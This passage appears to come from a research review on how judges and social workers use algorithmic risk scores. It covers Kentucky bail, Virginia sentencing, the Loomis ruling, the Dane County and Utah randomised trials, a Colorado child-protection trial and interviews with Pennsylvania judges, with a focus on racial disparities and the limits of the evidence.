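Another finding suggests how stereotypes might enter bail decisions. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate judges detained many more low-risk defendants. The increase was concentrated among defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for such crimes. One defendant's arrest is almost no evidence of the risk posed by the next, so this reaction made decisions harsher without making them more accurate.

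These results weaken the general case for discretion but do not support abolishing it, because a strict rule would also bind the judges who improve on the algorithm. Kentucky has tried a narrower solution, automatically releasing some people arrested for low-level offences without a judge's bail decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this programme cut the hours people spent in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the rearrest rate rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Automatic release prevents judges from reading scores unequally in the cases it covers, though the rules on who qualifies could still create a racial gap.

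### What the records leave out

Kentucky's data contain the bail decision and the facts behind the score, but not the phone call in which the judge heard about the case. Albright listened to eight sample calls from 2019, which included the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident from the police report. Nobody stated the defendant's race, but a name and a county can suggest it, and the forms that judges had in 2011 listed it. A researcher can't tell from the data whether a judge noticed the defendant's race, or whether the police description was unusually alarming.

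Comparing decisions before and after the law deals with part of this problem. If police had always described black defendants in more alarming terms, there should have been a gap before June 2011 too, and there was hardly any. But a recommendation can expose a difference that previously had no effect. Suppose a judge requires money bail above a risk of 20%, and estimates the risk at 25% for a white defendant and 32% for a black defendant. Both must pay. If the recommendation raises the judge's threshold to 30%, only the white defendant goes free without paying. A racial gap appears after the law, although the judge's view of each defendant hasn't changed.

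The judge's higher estimate for the black defendant might come from a stereotype, or from a fact in the police report that does predict failure. To find out, researchers would need to know whether black defendants who had to pay were riskier than white defendants with the same score who did not. Those who could not pay stayed in jail, so researchers cannot observe whether they would have missed court or committed a new crime if released. Random assignment of judges helped Angelova and colleagues estimate such missing outcomes, but Albright's racial comparison covers only the judges' decisions. It shows that black defendants gained less from the same recommendation, but not whether risk justified any of the difference.

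Even Angelova and colleagues' method depends on knowing what judges are supposed to achieve. Bail judges in the city they studied are allowed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so a higher rate of these failures at the same release rate counts as a worse result. The same calculation would not work for sentencing, where judges also weigh what the offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter crime.

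## Sentencing records: Virginia and the courts' own safeguards

Virginia has one of the best-studied records of what judges do with a risk score at sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison space, the legislature wanted a quarter of the drug and property offenders headed for jail or prison to receive other sentences instead. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the commission developed a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25%, began testing it in a few courts in 1997 and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

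### How the tool works

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the version that courts used until 2013. It covered people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony who had no current or past conviction for violence and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It excluded people who had sold large amounts of cocaine or whose offence carried a mandatory term.

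A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that added points for the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, prior felony convictions and past incarceration. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having been incarcerated five or more times. The total was meant to predict whether the person would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community.

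If the total fell below a cut-off, the officer ticked a box on the cover page labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing more than a year in prison, and probation or another sentence without confinement for someone facing jail. The judge could find the exact total on a later page, but the worksheet gave no probability of reoffending.

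A judge who ignored the ticked box did not have to explain why. Virginia requires a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the box only widened the range of sentences that counted as inside them, so both prison and the alternative complied. The commission reports that 84% of sentences for the main drug offences agreed with the guidelines in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how often judges follow the tool. Kentucky judges, by contrast, had to give at least a short reason for overriding a recommendation on bail.

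### What changed when judges saw the score

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac first compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who were similar in age, race, criminal history and recommended sentence. Only those below it had a ticked box. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The ticked box therefore affected sentences, although judges followed its recommendation in only 44% of the cases where it applied.

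Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. The tool was supposed to reduce incarceration, but neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed noticeably. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason to be harsher, although the tool never recommended harsher sentences.

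Crime did not fall, although moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced it. In the 2019 paper, the estimated rise in new felony convictions within three years is about one percentage point. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the later journal version, it is 0.8 points and not statistically significant.

One reason may be that the score was not very informative. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as riskier about 58% of the time. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with much more information did so 59% of the time. These figures are lower than those for most pretrial tools, partly because everyone in the sample had committed a similar kind of offence, which makes people harder to rank. The other likely reason is that judges had aims besides preventing crime, above all leniency toward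 the young.

The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and had shrunk by the third. In most later periods, the jump was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative sentence fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Some of the fall in alternative sentences could reflect changes in who counted as low risk, since the commission raised the cut-off in 2004 and revised the tool about a decade later. But the early shrinking of the jump suggests that judges lost interest once the training and novelty wore off, or found the score uninformative.

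Virginia's separate tool for sexual offenders could only recommend harsher sentences, by raising the top of the guideline range for people with high scores. But after Virginia introduced it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from public anger if someone they had sentenced leniently reoffended, which is close to Albright's explanation for the change in Kentucky.

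### Different sentences at the same score

The *Online Appendix* compares the sentences that people with the same risk score received in the first two years of statewide use. The table converts its estimates into approximate percentages. Each column adds another feature that the people compared share.

| Defendant | Same score | Also same recommended sentence | Also same judge | Also same alternative risk estimate |
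|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 15% longer | 12% longer | 13% longer |
| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 24% shorter | 23% shorter | 23% shorter |

About half of the racial gap comes from differences in the sentences that the guidelines recommend, which depend on the offence and criminal record. Comparing defendants who had the same judge reduces the gap only slightly, so differences between Virginia's courts explain little of it. In Kentucky, by contrast, the same comparison removed most of the racial difference in the effect of the bail law.

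The alternative risk estimate in the last column comes from the researchers' model, which used race as a predictor. If black defendants received longer sentences because they were more likely to reoffend than their scores indicated, this column should show a smaller gap. The gap is no smaller, but the model predicted reoffending so poorly that judges could easily have noticed something it didn't capture.

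Prosecutors may also be responsible for part of the gap. About 90% of felony cases in 2025 ended in guilty pleas, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, and many pleas involve a sentence negotiated with the prosecutor. Prosecutors could see the risk score during these negotiations. If they offered white defendants better deals at the same score, the gap would appear in the judges' sentences even if the judges only approved the agreements.

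Women and unemployed people also received shorter sentences than others with the same score. Unemployment added points to the score, but judges may have felt sympathy for someone who sold drugs or stole because of poverty.

### Did the score widen the racial gap?

Virginia's sentences were already unequal before 2002, so a racial gap between defendants with the same score does not mean that the score caused it. The 2019 paper found no statewide increase in the gap after judges began to see scores, though it could not rule out a 12% increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The *Online Appendix* estimates an increase of about 4%, with a margin of error from a 5% decrease to a 14% increase.

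An unchanged gap could still result from two opposite effects, as the overall incarceration rate did in the experiment with a poor and an affluent defendant. Among people with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than black defendants to score as low risk. This difference should have widened the gap. If it did not, the score may also have made some judges rely less on their own assumptions about race.

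The most worrying result in Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 paper concerns the half of judges who responded most to the tool, as measured by the jump at the cut-off. Under these judges, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the tool was introduced. Their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, although that estimate was less certain. Part of the change came from black defendants' higher scores, and the rest arose because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring black ones.

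This is the closest Virginia's records come to showing selective adherence. Stevenson and Doleac call it a red flag but hesitate to generalise, because judges who use the tool heavily may differ from others in many ways. Neither the abstract of the 2024 journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* nor its *Online Appendix* repeats the result.

The versions also differ on where judges treated black and white defendants unequally. An alternative abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that judges followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants. The full 2019 paper found no significant racial difference among people with a lenient recommendation, but it did find one among people without a recommendation. In this group, black defendants were about 3 percentage points less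 likely to receive an alternative sentence, which is a large difference because only 16% of the group received one.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulations in the *Online Appendix* help show how much this discretion matters. The simulations replace the actual sentences with those judges would have imposed under stricter rules. The table gives the resulting change in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants', compared with the period before the tool.

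| Rule for low-risk defendants | High-risk defendants keep their actual sentences | High-risk defendants with the same score and recommended sentence get the same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | 18% longer | 6% longer |
| No incarceration, or a year in jail if the guidelines recommended prison | 5% longer | 7% shorter |

Only the 18% figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but in both rows, treating high-risk defendants uniformly improves the result for black defendants by about 12 percentage points. Making judges follow every lenient recommendation could therefore widen the racial gap if they kept their discretion over everyone else. The increase is larger in the first row than in the second because releasing all low-risk defendants gives a bigger benefit to a group with relatively more white people.

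### When leniency expresses a value

Judges were more lenient toward young defendants than the tool recommended. Among defendants without a lenient recommendation, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to receive an alternative sentence. In a simulation in the 2019 paper, following the tool strictly would have raised the incarceration rate for young defendants by about 15 points relative to older ones. The actual rise was about 4 points.

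American law has long treated youth as a reason for mercy. States have separate courts for juveniles, and several have special provisions for offenders in their early twenties. Young people are more impulsive and more easily led than older adults, and many grow out of crime. A judge can therefore accept that a young defendant's high risk score is accurate and still think that prison would be undeserved or do lasting damage.

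Mental illness, addiction and lack of education can also raise risk while reducing blame. This conflict is harder to manage when judges can't see how much each factor counts towards a score. Stevenson and the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin found that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. A judge who sees only a high score may take it as a sign of dangerous character, without realising that it mostly reflects youth. The same judge might have treated youth as a reason for leniency if the report had stated it separately.

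This defence does not cover the longer sentences for black defendants, since no legal principle treats race as a reason for greater blame. But a judge's view of blame can depend on a stereotype. An official who thinks like the probation officers in Bridges and Steen's study may see a white 20-year-old's theft as a phase and a black 20-year-old's theft as the start of a criminal career.

One test would be to compare the reduction that young black and young white defendants receive for their age. If judges are applying a principle about youth, the reduction should be the same for similar offences and records. If it is larger for white defendants, the principle may be legitimate but judges are applying it unequally. Stevenson and Doleac report the effects of age and race separately, so their results don't show whether the reduction differs by race. Researchers could make the comparison using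 the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*, which records the scoring factors and recommendation in each case, if they add race from court records, as Stevenson and Doleac did.

Courts could also ask judges to record an estimate of risk separately from their reasons for the sentence. Researchers could then tell whether a judge disputes a young man's high score or accepts that he will probably reoffend but thinks he does not deserve prison. If the judge writes that he is unlikely to reoffend, researchers can check that prediction against what happens to similar people after release. Written reasons are not fully reliable, because a judge may be unaware of a bias or may cite youth only when already inclined to be lenient, but they would still show whether judges cite youth equally often for both groups.

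Blame is not supposed to matter in bail decisions, so if judges are as lenient toward young people at bail as at sentencing, lower blame cannot be the whole explanation. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults at bail too, perhaps because judges worry about what jail does to them.

### What Virginia's judges said

The legal scholar Brandon Garrett and the psychologist John Monahan studied Virginia's sentencing records and helped survey its judges. In 2016, 46% of the people who qualified for the tool scored as low risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence. Rates varied widely between judges and court districts.

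About half of the judges in the survey said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% said they relied primarily on judicial experience. A strong majority agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, so most of those who neglected the tool probably did not object to considering risk. Some had little faith in statistical prediction. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics". Others were not fully aware that the tool was available, and Virginia had given judges almost no training on the subject.

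A strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. The records support this complaint, because judges used alternative sentences more where more treatment was available. A judge may believe an addicted defendant is low risk but have no treatment place to offer. The resulting prison sentence would look like a rejection of the score, but explaining the score better would not have changed the sentence.

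If local shortages were mainly in places with many black defendants, they could produce a racial gap in how often low-risk people avoid prison. Comparing defendants who had the same judge changed the gap only slightly, which suggests that shortages were not the main cause of unequal sentences in Virginia. But a treatment programme can also accept some defendants and refuse others, and sentencing records might not show why.

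### *Loomis* and its warnings

Virginia left judges free to ignore a risk score, while Wisconsin's highest court tried to control how judges use one in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

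On appeal, Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, that the score assessed him from data about groups instead of as an individual, and that it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 listed questions and answers about his record, though not how the software weighed them.

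The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. It agreed with the state's corrections department that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, but the score cannot be the deciding factor. The presentence report in the case described the proper uses of COMPAS as identifying people who would benefit from treatment or other programmes and choosing which problems to address during supervision.

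These limits are difficult to enforce. Deciding whether someone can live safely in the community is often the same as deciding whether to send that person to prison. The trial judge in *Loomis* said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The higher court accepted that other factors independently supported the decision. But a judge may not notice a score's influence, just as Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice it.

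The approach also makes it easy for judges to cite a score only when it agrees with their existing view. A judge who already wants to impose prison can cite a high score as support alongside the other reasons, and one who receives a low score can leave it out. The ruling offers little protection against this confirmation bias, because a score that only confirms the judge's view is the least likely to cause trouble on appeal.

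The court's other safeguard was a set of written warnings about accuracy. Every presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment must tell the judge that:

- the company has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no study has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk
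- users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change

The third warning could lead judges to read equal scores differently by race. A judge who takes it seriously might discount a black defendant's high score but accept the same score for a white defendant. This discount would be accurate only if high scores overstated risk for black defendants, which ProPublica's Florida data did not show. The warning includes no guidance on whether or how much to adjust a score.

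Courts elsewhere have placed few restrictions on risk scores at sentencing. In *State v. Headley* (2019), Iowa's Supreme Court held that they "provide pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider". In 2023, Stevenson and Doleac counted 27 states that used some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more in which at least one county used or permitted it. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that states can adapt, also endorsed considering risk and praised Virginia's approach.

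### Do warnings change how people read a score?

The Wisconsin court expected its warnings to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested this with 878 Americans who had jury experience. They considered 50 real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

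The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions or their ability to identify who would reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the tool's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. The warnings also did not affect bail decisions when participants saw the tool's prediction from the start instead of first deciding without it.

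Participants followed the tool less when the researchers took stronger measures, adding striking graphical warnings, giving feedback and paying for correct answers. However, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports that they rejected the tool's advice more when it was closer to the truth. A general warning gives people a reason to distrust a score without helping them recognise which scores are wrong.

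Another experiment tested the warning about minority offenders on its own. Online workers predicted whether 40 real defendants would reoffend, with 75 workers in each group. Those who saw only the defendants' profiles were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who also saw COMPAS scores and 53.5% for those who saw the scores with the warning. These differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the workers mentioned the warning when asked how they had used the scores.

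In a follow-up without the warning, the researchers secretly lowered the displayed scores by up to three points for some workers and raised them by up to three for others. Workers shown the lowered scores rated the defendants 3.88 out of 10 on average, while those shown the raised scores rated the same defendants 5.96. Since incorrect scores changed people's judgement this much, a written caution beside a score may do little to remove its effect.

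Neither experiment involved judges or sentencing. Judges might take a warning from their own supreme court more seriously, or they might stop noticing a paragraph that appears in every report. The published accuracy figures also do not show whether the warning about minority offenders changed decisions for black and white defendants by different amounts.

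## Randomised trials and systematic reviews

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to separate the effect of a risk tool from everything else that changed in the same years. A randomised trial avoids this problem. The court computes a score for every defendant but shows it to the judge only in randomly chosen cases. The defendants whose scores are shown then differ from the rest only by chance, both in their criminal records and in what the police wrote about them. If judges treat the two groups more differently than chance would explain, seeing the score must be the reason.

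### What random assignment can answer

Researchers can't count how many people got cash bail unnecessarily, because they don't see what those people would have done without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment still lets them measure how much showing judges the score changes that number.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 700 would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, judges release 550 of those 700, so 150 get cash bail unnecessarily. With the score, judges release 580 of them, so 120 do. Researchers can see the 550 and the 580 but not the 700. They don't need it, because any other total, such as 800, also gives a fall of 30, provided that it is the same in both groups. Random assignment makes it the same, apart from chance. In general:

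change in unnecessary cash bail = trouble-free releases without the score − trouble-free releases with it

A trial can also directly test whether judges read the same score differently for different groups, because the court has a score on file even for people whose judge didn't see it. If seeing a score of 3 raises the use of cash bail by 5 percentage points for black defendants and by 1 point for white defendants, judges are reading that score differently by race. But researchers must divide the sample by race and score, which leaves few people in each group.

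This kind of trial compares decisions made with a report to decisions made without one. It provides little evidence about different ways of showing the score, because every judge who gets the report sees it in the same format. It also can't show whether a judge reacted to the score, the list of past offences or the recommendation, since the PSA report contains all three. To test wording, a court would have to assign different versions of the report at random.

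### Dane County, Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects decisions in a real criminal court. A clerk in Dane County numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA report if the number was even. The only judge who took part chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. The analysis covers the first arrests of 1,891 people during the first 12 months of a 30-month trial.

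The judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA report and 75.5% with it, according to counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The judge set cash bail about equally often without the report (25.2% of cases) and with it (25.6%), but the report changed who got cash bail. The rate rose from 43% to 52% among people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail and fell from 15% to 11% among those for whom it recommended a signature bond.

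The report did not clearly improve the judge's decisions. The share of all defendants who got a signature bond and were then arrested again was 22.4% without the report and 21.3% with it. The share who got a signature bond and were not arrested was 52.4% without the report and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail was 0.7 points lower with the report. Together, the error rate was 1.7 points lower, but the margin of error on a simple comparison of the two groups is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in their fuller analysis, which also covered missed court dates and violent arrests. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

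Following the PSA recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because more people would have got cash bail unnecessarily. Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, but they compared the two at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the local recommendations as they stood. Those recommendations were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge set it. The same scores might have done better with a more lenient table of recommendations.

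The next table, calculated from Imai and colleagues' counts, gives the share of each group that got cash bail.

| Defendants | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 28.7% of 366 | 29.9% of 368 |
| White men | 24.1% of 381 | 26.6% of 376 |
| Non-white women | 21.0% of 81 | 8.2% of 73 |
| White women | 20.9% of 115 | 20.6% of 131 |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the report had little effect on racial differences but seemed to widen the gap between men and women. With the report, the judge was more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward risky men. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and caution is sensible because the fall in cash bail among women comes almost entirely from non-white women, 17 of whom got cash bail without the report and 6 with it. The study did not estimate separate effects for white and non-white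 women because it had too few women.

The racial result is no more certain. Among men, the racial gap in cash bail narrowed from about 4.5 points to 3.3, but the margin of error on that change is about 9 points either way, so the report could have widened the gap by nearly 8 points or narrowed it by 10. The trial found no racial effect, but it could easily have missed one large enough to matter.

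### Utah

The Utah trial is about five times as large as the Dane County trial, with 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges in the Utah trial decide without a hearing, so Imai and colleagues could obtain all the information the judges saw. In Dane County, the judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family from a lawyer, and the researchers had no record of it.

The PSA recommended release but the judge still set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases without the report and 46.1% of all cases with it. Release without money bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6% of cases, a statistically significant increase. Nearly all of the increase was among people for whom the PSA recommended release, whose rate rose from 20% to 28%. The rate for everyone else barely changed, from 14.7% to 15.6%.

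In Utah, agreement between judges and the PSA rose from 42.3% to 48.3%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. The effect on defendants differed because the PSA was more lenient than Utah's judges but stricter than the judge in Dane County. To predict how a score will affect its jail population, a court therefore has to compare the score's recommendations with what its judges already do.

Utah's judges seem to have known something useful that the PSA did not capture. Among people the tool recommended for release but whose judges had not seen its report, 9.8% of those released were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Cash bail itself may have caused part of that difference, for example if people who couldn't pay lost their jobs while in jail. Across all cases, the published figures imply that about 16% of people were rearrested when judges did not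 see the report and 17% when they did. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the extra releases brought no clear increase in crime.

In the trial, 55% of people were non-white, but the paper's main analysis only adjusts for race, along with other characteristics, and doesn't compare the report's effect by race. A comparison like the one for men in Dane County would have a margin of error of about 3 points in Utah instead of 9. Utah was one of a series of sites with similar trials, and combining them could give an even better answer.

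### Triage scores

The Utah paper's main purpose is to propose a different kind of score. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not what will happen if the judge sets cash bail. Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs both, and divide defendants into four types:

- "safe": not arrested again under either decision
- "preventable": arrested again only if released without cash bail
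- "hopeless": arrested again under either decision
- "backlash": arrested again only if the judge sets cash bail

Nobody can know which type a particular person is, because the judge makes only one decision, but a score could estimate the chance of each. These two invented defendants have the same risk score:

| Defendant | Safe | Preventable | Hopeless | Backlash | Risk if released | Risk with cash bail |
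|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 5% | 35% | 10% | 40% | 45% |

The risk if released is the sum of the preventable and hopeless columns, and the risk with cash bail is the sum of the hopeless and backlash columns. Cash bail would cut A's risk by 30 percentage points and raise B's by 5, so a judge who treats them alike because both score 40% makes a mistake with at least one of them. A "triage score" would give the judge the chances of all four outcomes, to weigh against the harm from crime and from unnecessary detention.

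Imai and colleagues use the idea, without building such a score, to ask whether decisions in Utah were better with the PSA. They find that the answer depends on values. The more harm a person believes cash bail does, the more often decisions made with the PSA rate as better. The researchers also assume that their data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the chance of arrest. This is more believable than in most studies because they had the judges' full files.

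Triage scores would complicate any test for unequal treatment. If cash bail prevents crime by one defendant but not by another, a judge has a good reason to treat them differently even when their risk scores are the same. But a judge could also assume from a stereotype that members of one group will reoffend whatever the court does. Researchers would have to check that belief against estimates of how cash bail affects reoffending.

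### A child-protection trial with a different result

The best experimental evidence that a score can reduce unequal treatment comes from outside the courts. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years.

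Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. This is what would happen if workers began with a higher estimate of risk for Black children and corrected it when they saw a low score, whereas selective adherence would have left the gap in place.

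The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because the sample included only 170 Black children. Grimon and Mills divided them by score and by access to the tool, which left at least 23 in each group. A rate based on 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and more if some of them are siblings, because a team makes one decision for a household. The gap of 60 points is also surprisingly large for a county that investigated about 30% of reports overall. Across Black children at all scores, the tool reduced investigations by 13 points, but that estimate is also imprecise.

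Grimon and Mills checked hospital records to see whether reducing investigations had left children in danger. They found no sign of more harm among low-scoring Black children, though the sample was too small for this to be reassuring. Among all children, access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21% (p = 0.068) and lowered a combined index of harm (p = 0.046). Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but the changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps because of a software error.

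The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often with the tool than without it, so they weren't simply following the score. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to changes in the family's circumstances when its history was already summarised. Simulations suggest that following the score automatically would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

The workers in this setting had two advantages that a judge deciding bail alone lacks. They decided as a group and had to reach agreement, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams. They had also trained on examples in which the score was misleading, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history.

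The way workers talked about the score resembles the problem with COMPAS ranks. The screen showed a probability in one corner, but teams appear to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20. A score of 15 sounds close to the top of the scale, but it meant a 14% chance of foster care, compared with 48% for a score of 20. Because every team with access saw the same screen, the trial can't show whether displaying the percentage more prominently would have changed any decisions.

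### How a trial's design can change its result

Raji and Liu object that a trial can alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The judge in Dane County saw the report in only half of the cases. If judges follow a tool more when they see it more often, as in Raji and Liu's model, the trial will underestimate the effect of full adoption.

Suppose that when a judge and the tool disagree, the chance that the judge switches to the recommendation is 20% plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which the judge sees one. The chance is 40% in the trial and 60% after full adoption. If the tool would detain 30 more defendants out of every 100 than the judge would alone, the trial finds an increase in detention of 12 points, while full adoption would produce 18. The general formula is:

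underestimate = a × d / 2

Here a is the strength of the exposure effect (0.4 in this example), and d is the difference between the tool's detention rate and the judge's own (0.3). If judges stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, a trial that shows them only half the warnings will instead overestimate the effect.

Imai and colleagues looked for signs that the report in one Dane County case affected decisions in later ones, and found none. Raji and Liu reply that this test depends on the order of cases, so it would miss a judge whose habits reflect how often the report appears overall. They suggest randomising judges as well, so that some see the report in every case and others never do. Such a trial needs many judges, because with only a few, the decisions of one strict judge in either group could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

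Raji and Liu also simulated different patterns of exposure to the score with the Dane County data. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. A trial could therefore find a racial difference that partly reflects how often judges saw the score. But the simulations assume that judges respond to exposure in this way, which no trial has yet shown, and non-white women are the smallest group in the data.

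Grimon and Mills also considered whether workers might have applied what they learned from the tool to families without a score, which would have made the tool look less useful than it was. Workers said they had not consciously done so, and the benefits stayed about the same over the first three quarters of the trial.

### What the reviews conclude

Most research on the effects of risk tools is observational. In 2019 Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 such studies in a meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Use of a tool was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but if half of defendants were incarcerated without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that 39% were incarcerated with one.

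The quality of the studies is a better reason for doubt. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, as Kentucky did, so a difference in incarceration before and after adoption may be due to other parts of the reform.

In 2024, Spencer Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity. They found little evidence that risk tools had a disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on some groups than on others, but they found few high-quality studies. Their review is evidence against the claim that risk tools have already been shown to widen racial gaps in general. It is much weaker evidence that the tools are harmless, since even the well-designed trial in Dane County could have missed a change of several points.

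Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a wider range of research, but they did not search for studies systematically and warn that their selection may be skewed. They conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. They give considerable weight to the lack of a clear effect in Dane County and do not discuss the Utah trial. Utah's judges released nearly 30% more people without money bail when they saw the report. That effect is hard to dismiss, but the judges still rejected most of the report's recommendations for release. Both court trials concern bail, so the review's conclusion about sentencing has to rest on observational work such as the Virginia study.

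## Interviews and transcripts: how officials explain their use of scores

The Utah trial recorded how often judges rejected a recommendation for release, but not their reasons. Other researchers have interviewed judges or listened to officials as they made decisions. This work can reveal what court records miss, such as that a judge has never noticed the score on the form, or mentions it only when it supports the decision. It can't establish how much a score changes decisions or what causes the change, because the samples are small and mostly lack a comparison group. Officials may also be wrong about their own reasons, just as Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice that a score had changed how they weighed risk.

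### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. She asked about a tool that courts began using in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions, but the judge sees neither the total nor a risk label. If the total is low or high, the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" to suggest that the judge order a presentence report. If it is in between, the form reads "NA".

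Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting whether they ordered a report. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss approached 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than the rest, so the others are unlikely to have used the tool more.

Pruss gives three organisational reasons. First, judges had settled habits about presentence reports. Some ordered one after every trial and others almost never did, and in the two most populous counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Second, after years of public criticism, the commission had removed the most contested parts of the tool, including the scores. Third, judges had heard very little about it. One didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned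 a supervising judge during the interview. Another had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss.

About half the judges also worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and some mentioned racial bias or said that experienced judges did better without the tool. Pruss treats these objections as secondary because they mostly came up later in the interviews, when she asked about concerns. A small majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the justice system. More than half wanted different information, such as how each possible sentence would affect reoffending. Imai and colleagues' triage scores would estimate something similar for bail.

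The interviews also show why self-reports should be read with caution. Nine judges said that judges dislike being told what to do, but none thought this applied to themselves. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges.

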